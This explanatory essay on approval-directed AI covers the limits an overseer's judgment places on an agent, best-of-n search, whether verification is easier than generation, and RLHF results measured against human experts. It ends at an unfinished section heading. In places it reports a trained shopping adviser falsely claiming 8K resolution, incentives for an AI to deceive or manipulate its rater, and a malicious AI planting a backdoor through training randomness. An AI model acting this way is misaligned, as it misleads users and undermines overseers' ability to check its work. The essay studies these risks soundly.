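# Can an approval-directed AI exceed its overseer's judgment?

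## What is an approval-directed AI, and why would its overseer limit it?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses each action by predicting which one its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer is usually a person but can also be a group or a person working with AI assistants. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed the design in 2014. Most people thinking about AI safety at the time assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals, and asked how to make sure those goals were agreeable. Christiano wanted to see how much could be achieved by leaving out the goal and using a person's judgment of each action to guide the AI.

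Christiano himself pointed out an obvious drawback of the design. An agent that does whatever its overseer would approve of seems unable to do better than its overseer can judge.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's essay, which survives online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, has two characters: Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, the agent. For every action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimate:

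$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{rating}(a)]$$

The E stands for expectation. Arthur does not know what Hugh would say, so it averages over the answers he might give, weighting each by its probability. Hugh never has to see the action. In the simplest version Christiano sketches, Arthur estimates the number between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give each option if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

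An agent that pursues outcomes instead averages over the states of the world that might follow from its action. It picks the action whose consequences it expects to be best, whether or not anyone can see why. In Christiano's chess example, an ideal outcome-pursuing player makes good moves, while Arthur, the approval-directed player, makes moves that its overseer Hugh thinks are good. If Hugh is a weak player, Arthur will lose games that the other agent would win.

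Predicting Hugh's approval is also different from trying to obtain it. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), takes up a distinction that Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, drew in 2018. An agent that maximizes the evaluation Hugh ends up giving has a reason to deceive or manipulate him, since doing so can raise that evaluation. An approval-directed agent evaluates its plans by the judgment of Hugh as he is now, and the present Hugh disapproves of a plan to brainwash him. Byrnes doubts that the algorithms Christiano later proposed for building such agents would work well, and he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design, but he thinks the intuition is worth saving. He also explains the approach's drawback. The AI's thinking includes a model of its supervisor, so it depends on what the supervisor knows.

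### The ceiling

According to Christiano, Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than the lesser of their abilities allows. When Arthur is weaker, it overlooks good actions or mispredicts what Hugh would say about them. When Hugh is weaker, Arthur may well find the good action, but it correctly predicts that Hugh would mark it down and does something else. From here on, "the ceiling" means the limit in this second case, that an approval-directed agent's decisions can be no better than its overseer's ability to judge them.

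The formula is imprecise in two ways. People are better at some kinds of decisions than others, so the minimum has to apply to one kind of decision at a time. And "Hugh's ability" could mean his ability to come up with good actions or his ability to recognize them, which differ widely for most people. Christiano's reason for the limit, that the action must look good to Hugh, supports only the second meaning.

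Limiting the agent to Hugh's judgment does no harm while he is the better judge, but it begins to matter when the agent surpasses him. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for that in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI systems at human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as systems move further beyond it.

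Suppose Arthur becomes so capable that it predicts Hugh perfectly. Its uncertainty disappears, the expected rating of each action is simply the rating Hugh would give, and the rule selects whatever stands at the top of Hugh's own ranking. Hugh could have had the same result by ranking the options himself and telling Arthur to take the first. Christiano describes this agent as "doing exactly what Hugh instructs", and min(A, H) is then just H. Further intelligence in Arthur buys nothing. (The ranking in question does cover every option, each considered at length, which is more than Hugh in person would ever have time for.)

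A reader commenting on *recent ai safety work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how Arthur would differ from an upload of Hugh, a running copy of his mind. The respondent answered that an approval-directed agent does not simulate a person, just as a goal-directed agent does not simulate the universe. Each makes predictions as well as it can, and Arthur comes to resemble an emulation only in the limit. The respondent added that the overseer can use the agent's help when deciding what to approve. Arthur then maximizes the approval of Hugh and Arthur together, so H is no longer Hugh's unaided ability.

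The minimum is an upper bound, and a careless rating scheme can leave Arthur well below it. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could fix this by marking down the gamble itself, or by grading by the stakes, with a terrible rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for needless caution. If needless waiting earned 0.995, for example, waiting would have an expected rating of about 0.995 against 0.99 for driving, and Arthur would wait.

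Christiano argues in Arbital's *Act based agents* that an overseer has reason to accept these limits because their source also helps make the system safe. Such systems "only have as much foresight as the user", which he thinks is partly why they are robust. The agent does not take an action if people cannot see how it helps them, so it misses some brilliant plans but also avoids harmful ones that nobody would have recognized as harmful.

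### Four senses of exceeding the overseer

To exceed Hugh's judgment can mean at least four things. Suppose Hugh is a decent club chess player.

- *Scale*: doing more work at the same standard. Arthur plays a thousand games at once, and every move is one Hugh would have settled on after long thought.
- *Discovery*: finding better actions than the overseer would have thought of. Arthur proposes a sacrifice that would never have occurred to Hugh, who sees that it wins as soon as he looks at the line.
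- *Correction*: being right where the overseer's considered verdict is wrong. Hugh studies the sacrifice for as long as he likes and still thinks it loses, and it wins.
- *Reach*: acting where the overseer can form no verdict. The point of the move lies forty moves ahead, and after all his study Hugh has no opinion.

The ceiling seems to forbid correction and reach but permit scale and discovery. It permits scale because the minimum limits the quality of each decision, not how many Arthur makes. It permits discovery only because H is Hugh's ability to judge. If H were his skill at thinking up moves, Arthur could never surprise him with a good one.

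Arthur's design prevents it from correcting Hugh's considered judgment. If Hugh on reflection prefers the losing move, an Arthur that predicts him accurately will play it. Arthur also can't reach beyond what Hugh understands, because Hugh's ratings give it no way to rank plans he can't evaluate. Byrnes imagines an AI that is supposed to invent new nanotechnology and is deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A supervisor who doesn't know what the phrase means can't evaluate the plan. He might give a low rating to everything he can't follow, in which case Arthur drops the plan, or he might rate all such plans alike, which leaves Arthur no reason to choose among them. He could also take Arthur's word for it, but then he would be judging Arthur rather than the plan.

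The line between discovery and correction depends on how long the overseer has looked and what he has seen. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the grandmaster Lee Sedol that became famous as Move 37. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes how it baffled top players, who first thought it was a blunder and understood after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating the move during the game would have needed correcting, but by the next day he would have approved it.

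### Christiano's five replies

If Hugh's ability caps Arthur's, Hugh might as well do the work himself. Christiano gives five reasons why he might not:

- Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once and spend his actual time on something else.
- The hypothetical Hugh can think about each decision for much longer than would be practical if he really had to make it.
- He can rate small internal steps in place of finished decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines to explore next.
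- He can draw on extra resources, including powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.
- His capabilities can grow as needed, with one approval-directed system advising him on, or itself overseeing, a more capable successor (bootstrapping).

Only the reply about hypothetical ratings leaves the AI limited by the overseer's judgment. It lets the AI apply that judgment at a larger scale, which Christiano notes is often the whole point of automation. The other replies try to improve the judgment of H, the overseer.

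The simplest way to improve Hugh's judgment is to let him think longer. But Christiano warns that someone who thinks for a very long time may end up with different priorities, or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano is more comfortable with what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Past some point, more reflection may produce verdicts that are no longer recognizably Hugh's.

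The reply about small steps is the most ambitious of the five. If Arthur makes billions of tiny decisions a second and Hugh (hypothetically) thinks hard about each, Christiano expects the resulting system to be much smarter than Hugh. He accepts that it may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and considers that a feature. On this view, Hugh's judgment limits each step he rates but not the combined result. The argument requires that Hugh can recognize a good step and that good steps combine into good decisions. The first condition looks fairly safe in chess, where a club player knows that it makes sense to examine captures and checks early, even when he can't say which capture wins. Christiano defends the second by arguing that if Hugh is coherent, approving each step leads to behavior he would approve of overall. That is much less obvious for, say, a business strategy or a research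 program, where a series of sensible steps can produce a foolish result.

At the end of the essay, Christiano lists three big concerns, including whether an approval-directed agent can be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer. He calls himself cautiously optimistic.

### Ratings and outcomes in training

The closest thing to Arthur in wide use is a family of training methods for language models. The simplest trains a model to copy demonstrations, which are examples of a human doing a task. Elsewhere on Arbital, Christiano distinguishes this from approval-direction. An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, while an approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of. An imitator that copies Hugh faithfully cannot discover actions that Hugh would not choose himself.

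Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes closer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts those preferences. Finally, the first model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A standard reward model gives each output a score r such that the probability of people preferring output x to output y is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ is a curve rising from 0 to 1. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap widens.

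The reward model plays roughly the same role as Arthur's guess about Hugh. However, the people supplying the data often make quick comparisons, whereas Hugh deliberates for hours. The model's score is also only a proxy for what those people want, and Lambert warns that training is prone to over-optimization, in which, past some point, true quality falls as the predicted rating rises.

Outcome-based training rewards an agent for measured results, whether or not anyone judged its steps to be good. In mathematics and programming, developers can have software check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey, describes the typical signal as a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail. The main statistical difficulty then shifts from working out what people want from noisy comparisons to finding a rare success among an enormous number of possible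 responses. The survey treats human feedback and outcome-based training as complements, since a checker usually captures a narrow notion of quality and subjective tasks still need human feedback.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) use Christiano's limit to argue for rewards based on outcomes. They write that relying on human "prejudgement" usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its rater underappreciates. They want rewards that come from the world, such as exam results for a tutoring system or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. People can supply such rewards too, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good rather than judging its recipe in advance.

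Farquhar and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, made the opposite choice and tested it. They cite Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar target to theirs. An ordinary reinforcement learner picks the action that maximizes its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. Their method, MONA, replaces the later rewards with the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without observing what the action leads to. This is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step schemes that score well and that no human would catch.

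How much approval limits the AI depends on whether the overseer rates its actions immediately or on reflection. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping advisers, with a larger model playing the customer. They scored real benefit as −1 for a purchase that missed the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. When the customer rated the advice on the spot, satisfaction rose during training while real benefit fell below zero, and one adviser claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the same customer model saw a simulated outcome before rating, real benefit rose and ended positive. The customers and outcomes were simulated, though a user study with real participants also favored rating after the outcome.

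Christiano included hindsight among the resources he offered Hugh, but Farquhar and colleagues advise against it for future superhuman systems. An overseer who rates actions by their results, even simulated ones, can reward a scheme he would not have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prefer ratings based on foresight, with other methods to deal with misleading advice like the shopping models gave.

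## How much better than the overseer can an agent do by searching among options the overseer can judge?

An approval-directed agent limited by its overseer's judgment can still discover good options that the overseer would have missed, because people often recognize good work that they could not have produced. The agent can generate many options and choose one using the overseer's judgment or its own prediction of that judgment.

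### Choosing the best of many

Suppose Arthur writes n drafts of a report, Hugh rates them, and Arthur hands in the one with the highest rating. This method is called best-of-n. Each draft has a true quality q, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so about one in six drafts has a quality above 1. Hugh can't observe q. His rating is r = q + e, where the error e is an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance s². If s = 0, he is a perfect judge. If s = 1, his errors vary as much as the drafts' quality does, and he picks the better of two drafts 75% of the time.

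Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, that is, the average value of the highest one. The ratings have variance 1 + s², so the top rating among n drafts averages m(n)√(1 + s²). Some of that is luck, because a draft can come first by being good or by getting a generous error. For normal variables, a draft rated r has an expected quality of r/(1 + s²). Multiplying the two gives the expected true quality of the draft that Arthur hands in:

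$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{best}}] = \frac{m(n)}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

| Drafts | Perfect judge (s = 0) | s = 1 (picks the better of two 75% of the time) | s = 3 (60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

With s = 1, the best-rated of 16 drafts has an expected quality of about 1.25, which only one draft in nine exceeds. The best-rated of 1,000 reaches 2.29, which one in ninety exceeds. Even with the poor judge at s = 3, who does little better than a coin toss when comparing two drafts, choosing among 1,000 drafts raises expected quality by a full unit. The returns diminish quickly, though. Going from 1,000 drafts to a million adds about as much as going from one draft to 16.

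Zero on this scale is the average quality of Arthur's drafts. If Hugh's own reports also average about 0, Arthur needs only 16 drafts to beat him comfortably. If Hugh's reports average 2, Arthur needs a few hundred drafts to match him when s = 1. Hugh probably wouldn't read that many, so Arthur has to predict most of the ratings. If those predictions add an independent error with variance t², then s² + t² replaces s² in the formula. With s and t both equal to 1, the expected quality of the best of 1,000 drafts falls from 2.29 to 1.87.

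All of this assumes that rating errors are independent of the drafts' quality and of each other, and normally distributed with the same spread for every draft. If some bad drafts look superb to Hugh, a wider search is more likely to find one, which can lead to over-optimization. Arthur also has to produce some good drafts, and if he never comes up with the key idea, writing a thousand drafts won't supply it.

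### Rating the steps of a search

Hugh can also apply his judgment before there is a finished option to rate. Christiano's chess program, for example, explores the lines that Hugh thinks are worth exploring. If each position offers 30 legal moves, there are about 590 trillion lines ten moves long, counting both sides' moves. If the program examines only the three moves Hugh considers most promising in each position, 59,049 lines remain. Hugh couldn't work through that many at the board, but he would endorse every choice about what to look at. Christiano's claim that the resulting system can be "much smarter than Hugh" comes from applying Hugh's judgment to far more positions than he could consider himself.

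Judging unfinished work can save far more effort than judging finished work. Opening a lock with a 20-digit combination may take 10²⁰ attempts if each attempt is a whole combination. If a judge can tell after each digit whether the sequence so far could still open the lock, 200 attempts are enough. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* studies this situation for language models. It proves that even in very simple settings, a "process verifier" that checks whether the beginning of a text can be extended into one that meets the requirements can make an intractable problem tractable.

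A human overseer rarely judges half-finished work that reliably, and mistakes accumulate over the steps. If Hugh has a 5% chance of dismissing the right move at each of ten steps, the search keeps the right line of moves only 60% of the time. With a 1% chance, it does so 90% of the time. The method works well where people have good instincts about what is worth trying next.

Rating the steps can also let Arthur correct Hugh, which it can't do when it follows his ratings of finished moves. Suppose Hugh thinks for an hour about a knight sacrifice and still prefers a quiet move. An Arthur built from many small decisions, each of which Hugh would approve, may play the sacrifice anyway, because some of the 59,049 lines show that the sacrifice wins. It still follows Hugh's judgment about how to think about moves. The overly subtle decisions that Christiano accepts in his Arbital essay can arise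 this way, and Hugh can no longer check them just by looking.

Christiano sees another advantage in rating the steps. An agent that searches for whatever Hugh rates highest may find actions that he overrates because he doesn't understand them. If Hugh's approval also governs the agent's internal decisions, the agent has no reason to look for such actions, since Hugh wouldn't approve of that search.

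But Hugh can't approve everything. Working out whether he would approve of a step itself takes many smaller steps, so a system that consulted his approval at every level would never get started. Christiano proposes that the lowest levels run on ordinary code and learned rules of thumb, which people choose because they lead to approved behavior. In a modest example from his own programming, he had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization, and the rule performed poorly. He could instead have labeled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice or to ask him when it was unsure. He concedes that data on what people approve of is much scarcer than data on cause and effect.

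### Is evaluating easier than generating?

Searching helps Hugh little if he judges the work as badly as he does it. Christiano thinks this is rarely a problem. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replies that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

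Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, built a research plan on the same idea. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposes that AI systems generate most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. His evidence comes largely from ordinary life. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones that they couldn't build. Companies evaluate employees with much less effort than the jobs take. If they couldn't, he argues, companies that evaluated their employees would lose out to those that didn't. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Leike made the slightly narrower claim that evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

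His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take 12 hours in total. In an experiment there, reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This somewhat overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong. Still, the reviews provide a lot of information about a paper's quality for about 1% of the effort of writing it.

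A wide search would take Hugh a long time if he had to rate every paper himself. By the same estimates, at three hours a paper, he could rate 16 papers in 48 hours, but 1,000 would take him 3,000 hours, three times as long as writing one. Monperrus, a software researcher, describes a similar mismatch in programming, where AI generates code much faster than people can review it. He expects overloaded reviewers to approve work without checking it. An approval-directed agent avoids most of the rating work by predicting ratings, but people still have to supply enough careful ratings for the predictions to be accurate.

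In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that confidence in evaluation comes from looking at convenient cases. He traces it to NP, a class of computer science problems whose solutions are, roughly, easy to check. Many NP problems appear to be very hard to solve, and people take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving in general. But NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth offers a counterexample from outside NP. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes running, but no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

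A reply under the post objects that Hugh doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't follow, he can ask for a clearer one. Similarly, if he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of checking it with precise instruments. Wentworth's side answers that this handles borderline cases but not adversaries, because someone who wants to fool Hugh will look for a program that seems obviously fine to him and isn't.

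The two sides also disagree about how often buyers get what they want in everyday life. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find flaws he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers don't fix such flaws because buyers can't see them. Leike himself gives a similar example, nutritional supplements, which often don't contain what their makers claim because consumers can't test them. But one commenter on Wentworth's post says that when he looks into popular products, he mostly finds clever features he hadn't noticed and couldn't have invented.

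Wentworth's refrigerator example doesn't settle whether evaluating is easier than generating, even if he is right about refrigerators. Another commenter points out that "verification is easier than generation" is a different claim from "verification is easy". Wentworth might overlook many faults in a refrigerator and still find it much easier to choose one than to build a better one. Arthur can outperform Hugh as long as verification is easier than generation, because Arthur's choice only has to beat what Hugh would have made.

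Wentworth worries about cases where beating Hugh isn't enough. In the discussion of the same post, he argues that a single property can prevent people from delegating the work of making an AI system safe, if their survival depends on that property and they can't easily verify it. He also objects, in a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, that choosing the research that looks most promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer.

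### A proof, a program and a strategy

A mathematical proof is close to the ideal case for Christiano and Leike's argument. Finding one may take years, but each step has to follow from earlier steps by agreed rules, so a reader can check it line by line. A computer can check a fully formal proof. With a nearly perfect judge, Arthur can be very unreliable and still useful. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a valid proof, and 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance. Proofs written for human readers are riskier because a reader can miss a gap, but checking them still takes far less work than finding them.

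A software design with a hidden flaw is harder to judge. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses a website like Instagram as an example of easy verification, since a team of engineers needs years to write the code and anyone can quickly check that the site works. But Hugh won't find a hidden flaw just by trying the site. He can reject the design if he finds one input that makes it fail, but to accept it safely he has to know that no such input exists.

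Christiano's side of the debate has a good answer to part of this. It may be very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm one that somebody points out. A commenter under Wentworth's 2022 post tested this on results from the underhanded C competition, whose entrants hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once somebody had explained them. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formally study a related gap, between finding true statements about a program and checking statements that somebody else supplies, and show in what sense finding them is harder. So it would help Hugh if Arthur supplied specific claims about the design along with the design. Another commenter replies that fixing one reported flaw after another never shows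 that none are left.

Writing the program himself also lets Hugh stick to techniques he understands, whereas a reviewer has to deal with whatever arrives. Many websites shift this burden back to the writer by having users write posts in a simple formatting language instead of HTML, the full language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. Leike accepts that code is difficult to review if reviewers can't run it for fear that it contains a trap, and says that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier. He also describes how a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness used in training, which an evaluator who had never heard of the trick would miss.

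Whether Hugh should delegate the design depends on how often he would make such mistakes himself. Suppose half of Arthur's designs have a serious hidden flaw, and Hugh catches 90% of the flawed ones without rejecting any good ones. His checking reduces the share of flawed designs from 50% to about 9%, but if only 5% of his own designs have such flaws, he would be safer doing the work himself. Hugh may accept the extra risk if Arthur's designs are better in other ways and a flaw would take an afternoon to repair, but he shouldn't if a flaw would cause a bank to collapse.

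Suppose instead that Arthur proposes a 30-year plan for a country's energy supply. Hugh can't check it line by line, because whether it works depends on how other countries, companies and voters respond, how the government answers them, and so on. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post suggests that judging whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world may belong with PSPACE problems. These are thought to be harder than NP problems and include working out who wins certain games when both sides play perfectly. Hugh can't learn much by trying the plan either, since the results would take decades to arrive and he gets only one attempt.

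Even the results may not tell the overseer who was right. Wentworth imagines an expensive one-time project in which 100 workers must each do their part correctly. The project fails, and a worker who built one component still doesn't know whether he did his part correctly. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, says he thinks human evaluation has a decent record in biology, physics and computer science, and a worse one in philosophy and in predictions about the distant future.

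Long-term strategy therefore supports Wentworth's doubts about how well people evaluate. It is weaker evidence that generating is easier than evaluating, since someone who can't tell a good 30-year plan from a bad one will also struggle to write a good one. Hugh may still do better by reading 16 plans than by writing his own, because one of them may mention a risk he overlooked. If he is the poor judge in the table, with s = 3, he can expect a gain of about half a unit, or less if he is biased toward a certain kind of plan.

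Carlsmith proposes automating alignment research by starting with work that people can evaluate. He is most optimistic about research they can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. AI systems could do a great deal of this research, and people could use the results to help automate the conceptual work that is harder to judge.

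## Have models trained on human ratings surpassed the people who trained them?

An agent that searches relies on people to recognize good work every time it acts, whereas preference training uses that ability in advance and builds the result into the model. Often some of the people who train such a model write demonstrations and others rate outputs, so the model can surpass the writers while still depending on the raters.

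### A backflip that nobody demonstrated

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train agents on tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but can't demonstrate it. One of their agents controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It's easy to tell whether Hopper has done a backflip, but hardly anyone could make it do one by setting the force at each joint from moment to moment.

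The system shows a person two video clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says they can't be compared. A reward model learns from these choices while the agent trains on the model's scores, and the agent's new behavior supplies more clips to compare. The reward model uses the σ formula from the section on ratings, with the predicted rewards summed over each clip, and it assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. People judge less than 1% of what the agent does.

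Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves but never demonstrated a backflip.

They also trained agents on eight standard robotics tasks and hid the score from them. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched others that trained on the score itself. On a task with a four-legged robot, human ratings worked better than artificial ratings computed from the true score, apparently because the raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The agents did less well at video games. With human ratings, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

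### Summaries that beat the originals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied the method to language. They used Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary. They first trained a model to copy those summaries, then gave it preference training based on paid raters' comparisons, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

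Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. The model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, won 43% of its comparisons. A perfect copy of the Reddit users should win about half the time against them, so the smaller model did more than copy them well. A 6.7-billion-parameter version won about 65% of the time even after the researchers adjusted for length, which matters because longer summaries can win by including more.

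But the people the model beat were Reddit users summarizing their own posts for free. A commentary on *Learning to summarize with human feedback* points out that these summaries vary in quality, so beating them doesn't make the model superhuman. Stiennon and colleagues also didn't test spending the same money on excellent demonstrations. If they had paid their raters to write careful summaries, a model trained to copy those might have closed some of the gap. The commentary does mention that the model also outperformed the copying model on news articles, although its preference training had included none, which is hard to explain as a quirk of Reddit.

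### Why ratings can go further than copying

Suppose that summaries, like the drafts in the previous section, vary in quality with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A model that copies human summaries perfectly produces the same mixture of good and bad ones, so its average is also 0. More demonstrations make the copy more faithful but don't raise the average. The model can do slightly better by always giving its most typical answer, which leaves out the slips that individual writers make, but to do much better it needs demonstrations from better writers.

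Suppose the model writes two summaries of the same post and a person chooses between them. If that person picks the better one 75% of the time, like the judge in the previous section, the winners have an average quality of 0.40. Training then makes the model more likely to write summaries like the winners, so its new average is about 0.40. If the process repeats and the summaries stay as varied as before, the average rises by another 0.40 each round and reaches 2.0 after five rounds. Only one in 44 of the original human summaries was that good. The model can reach this level without anyone writing summaries that good for it to copy, because the person only has to judge which of two summaries is better.

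The gains don't continue at this rate, because training toward the winners makes the model's summaries more alike. If their spread halves and the judge's errors stay the same size, the gain per round falls from 0.40 to 0.13. People also have to keep rating new outputs as the model changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had not been trained on comparisons of the kind of play the agent ended up with. Stiennon and colleagues found a related problem, over-optimization, when they trained their summarizer too hard toward high predicted ratings.

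Researchers at Meta came to a similar view while building a chatbot. Many of them had at first preferred demonstrations, which carry more information per example. In *Llama 2* (2023), they write that a model trained on demonstrations is limited by how well its most skilled annotators can write, while people can still usefully compare two answers that are better than any they could write. They suggest that ratings are the main reason language models now write better than human annotators on some tasks. This is a conjecture, though a natural one given the summarization results.

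### Rated above whom?

Comparisons of AI and human work can support three different claims: that people rate the AI's work above that of an ordinary person or professional, that they rate it above the work of the best experts, or that it is correct by some standard that doesn't depend on the raters.

There is now a lot of evidence that raters prefer AI work to that of ordinary professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks in 44 occupations, collected from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the work without being told who had produced it, and spent over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the chatbot Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Anthropic's Claude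 Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT‑5.5 had reached 84.9%.

This is OpenAI's own figure, and it counts ties. The human work came from experienced professionals, not necessarily the best in their fields. The ratings are also noisy. Two expert graders agreed 71% of the time, as one would expect if each picked the truly better piece about 82% of the time and their errors were independent. The graders also partly rewarded appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, but The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, noted that it still lagged far behind people on plain-text tasks.

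Medical studies have found similar results. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 doctors rated answers to 85 cases without knowing who had written them, and gave every AI system higher marks than their fellow doctors. The lead was smaller for accuracy, where the main system averaged 2.45 out of 3 and the doctors 2.28. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), specialists scored consultations on 58 simulated cases. The AI and the human audiologists differed most in whether they escalated cases appropriately. Both raters judged that the humans failed to do so in 17 consultations and the AI in one. The developers built the system using a rubric, which may have given it an advantage in a test scored by rubric.

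The evidence that AI beats the best experts is more mixed. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) reports one of the better results for AI. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases in which an expert reasons through to a diagnosis. Five doctors compared these discussions with ones written by an AI system called CaBot. They correctly identified whether the expert or CaBot had written a discussion in only 26% of 62 attempts, which is worse than chance. They also rated CaBot higher for the quality of its diagnoses, justifications and citations, and for how engaging it was. The ratings covered only 22 cases.

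It is easier for an AI to write a good answer to a complete case description than to find out what is wrong with someone in a live consultation. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), primary-care doctors equaled or outperformed an AI "co-clinician" in every area, with 30 telehealth consultations for each. The doctors scored 84% on working out the possible diagnoses and the AI scored 73%. The AI was furthest behind on empathy, checking what patients had understood, and taking a thorough medical history.

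The result can also depend on who does the rating. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, a medical AI system, with answers by the doctors who had written the cases. Residents, who are still in training, chose AMIE's answer 67% of the time, compared with 55% for fellows, who are further along, and 36% for consultants, the most senior. When the same doctors scored the answers on specific criteria, AMIE scored higher on all five. For example, it included the probable diagnosis in 91% of cases, compared with 80% for the human answers.

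Writing shows the same split. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human excerpts to those of AI models working from a prompt. The odds of their picking the AI's excerpt as better written were about 1 to 8. The study's 516 college-educated general readers favored the AI's writing. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more about writing quality, with a score of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. So the trained readers were probably responding to something in the text and not just to personal taste.

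The finding in that paper's title comes from models trained on the books themselves. Readers preferred these models' output to that of expert writers. This training used examples rather than ratings. The result fits the argument about copying, because the examples a model learns from can be better than what an expert writes for a study.

An approval-directed agent would face the same split. If Hugh is a general reader, Arthur can satisfy him with prose that a trained reader would reject, and so beat expert writers by Hugh's standard. Medical patients may be in Hugh's position. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), Australians preferred an AI-written medical summary to a human one, and they judged its empathy mostly by wording, such as whether it used people's names.

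### Persuading people instead of pleasing them

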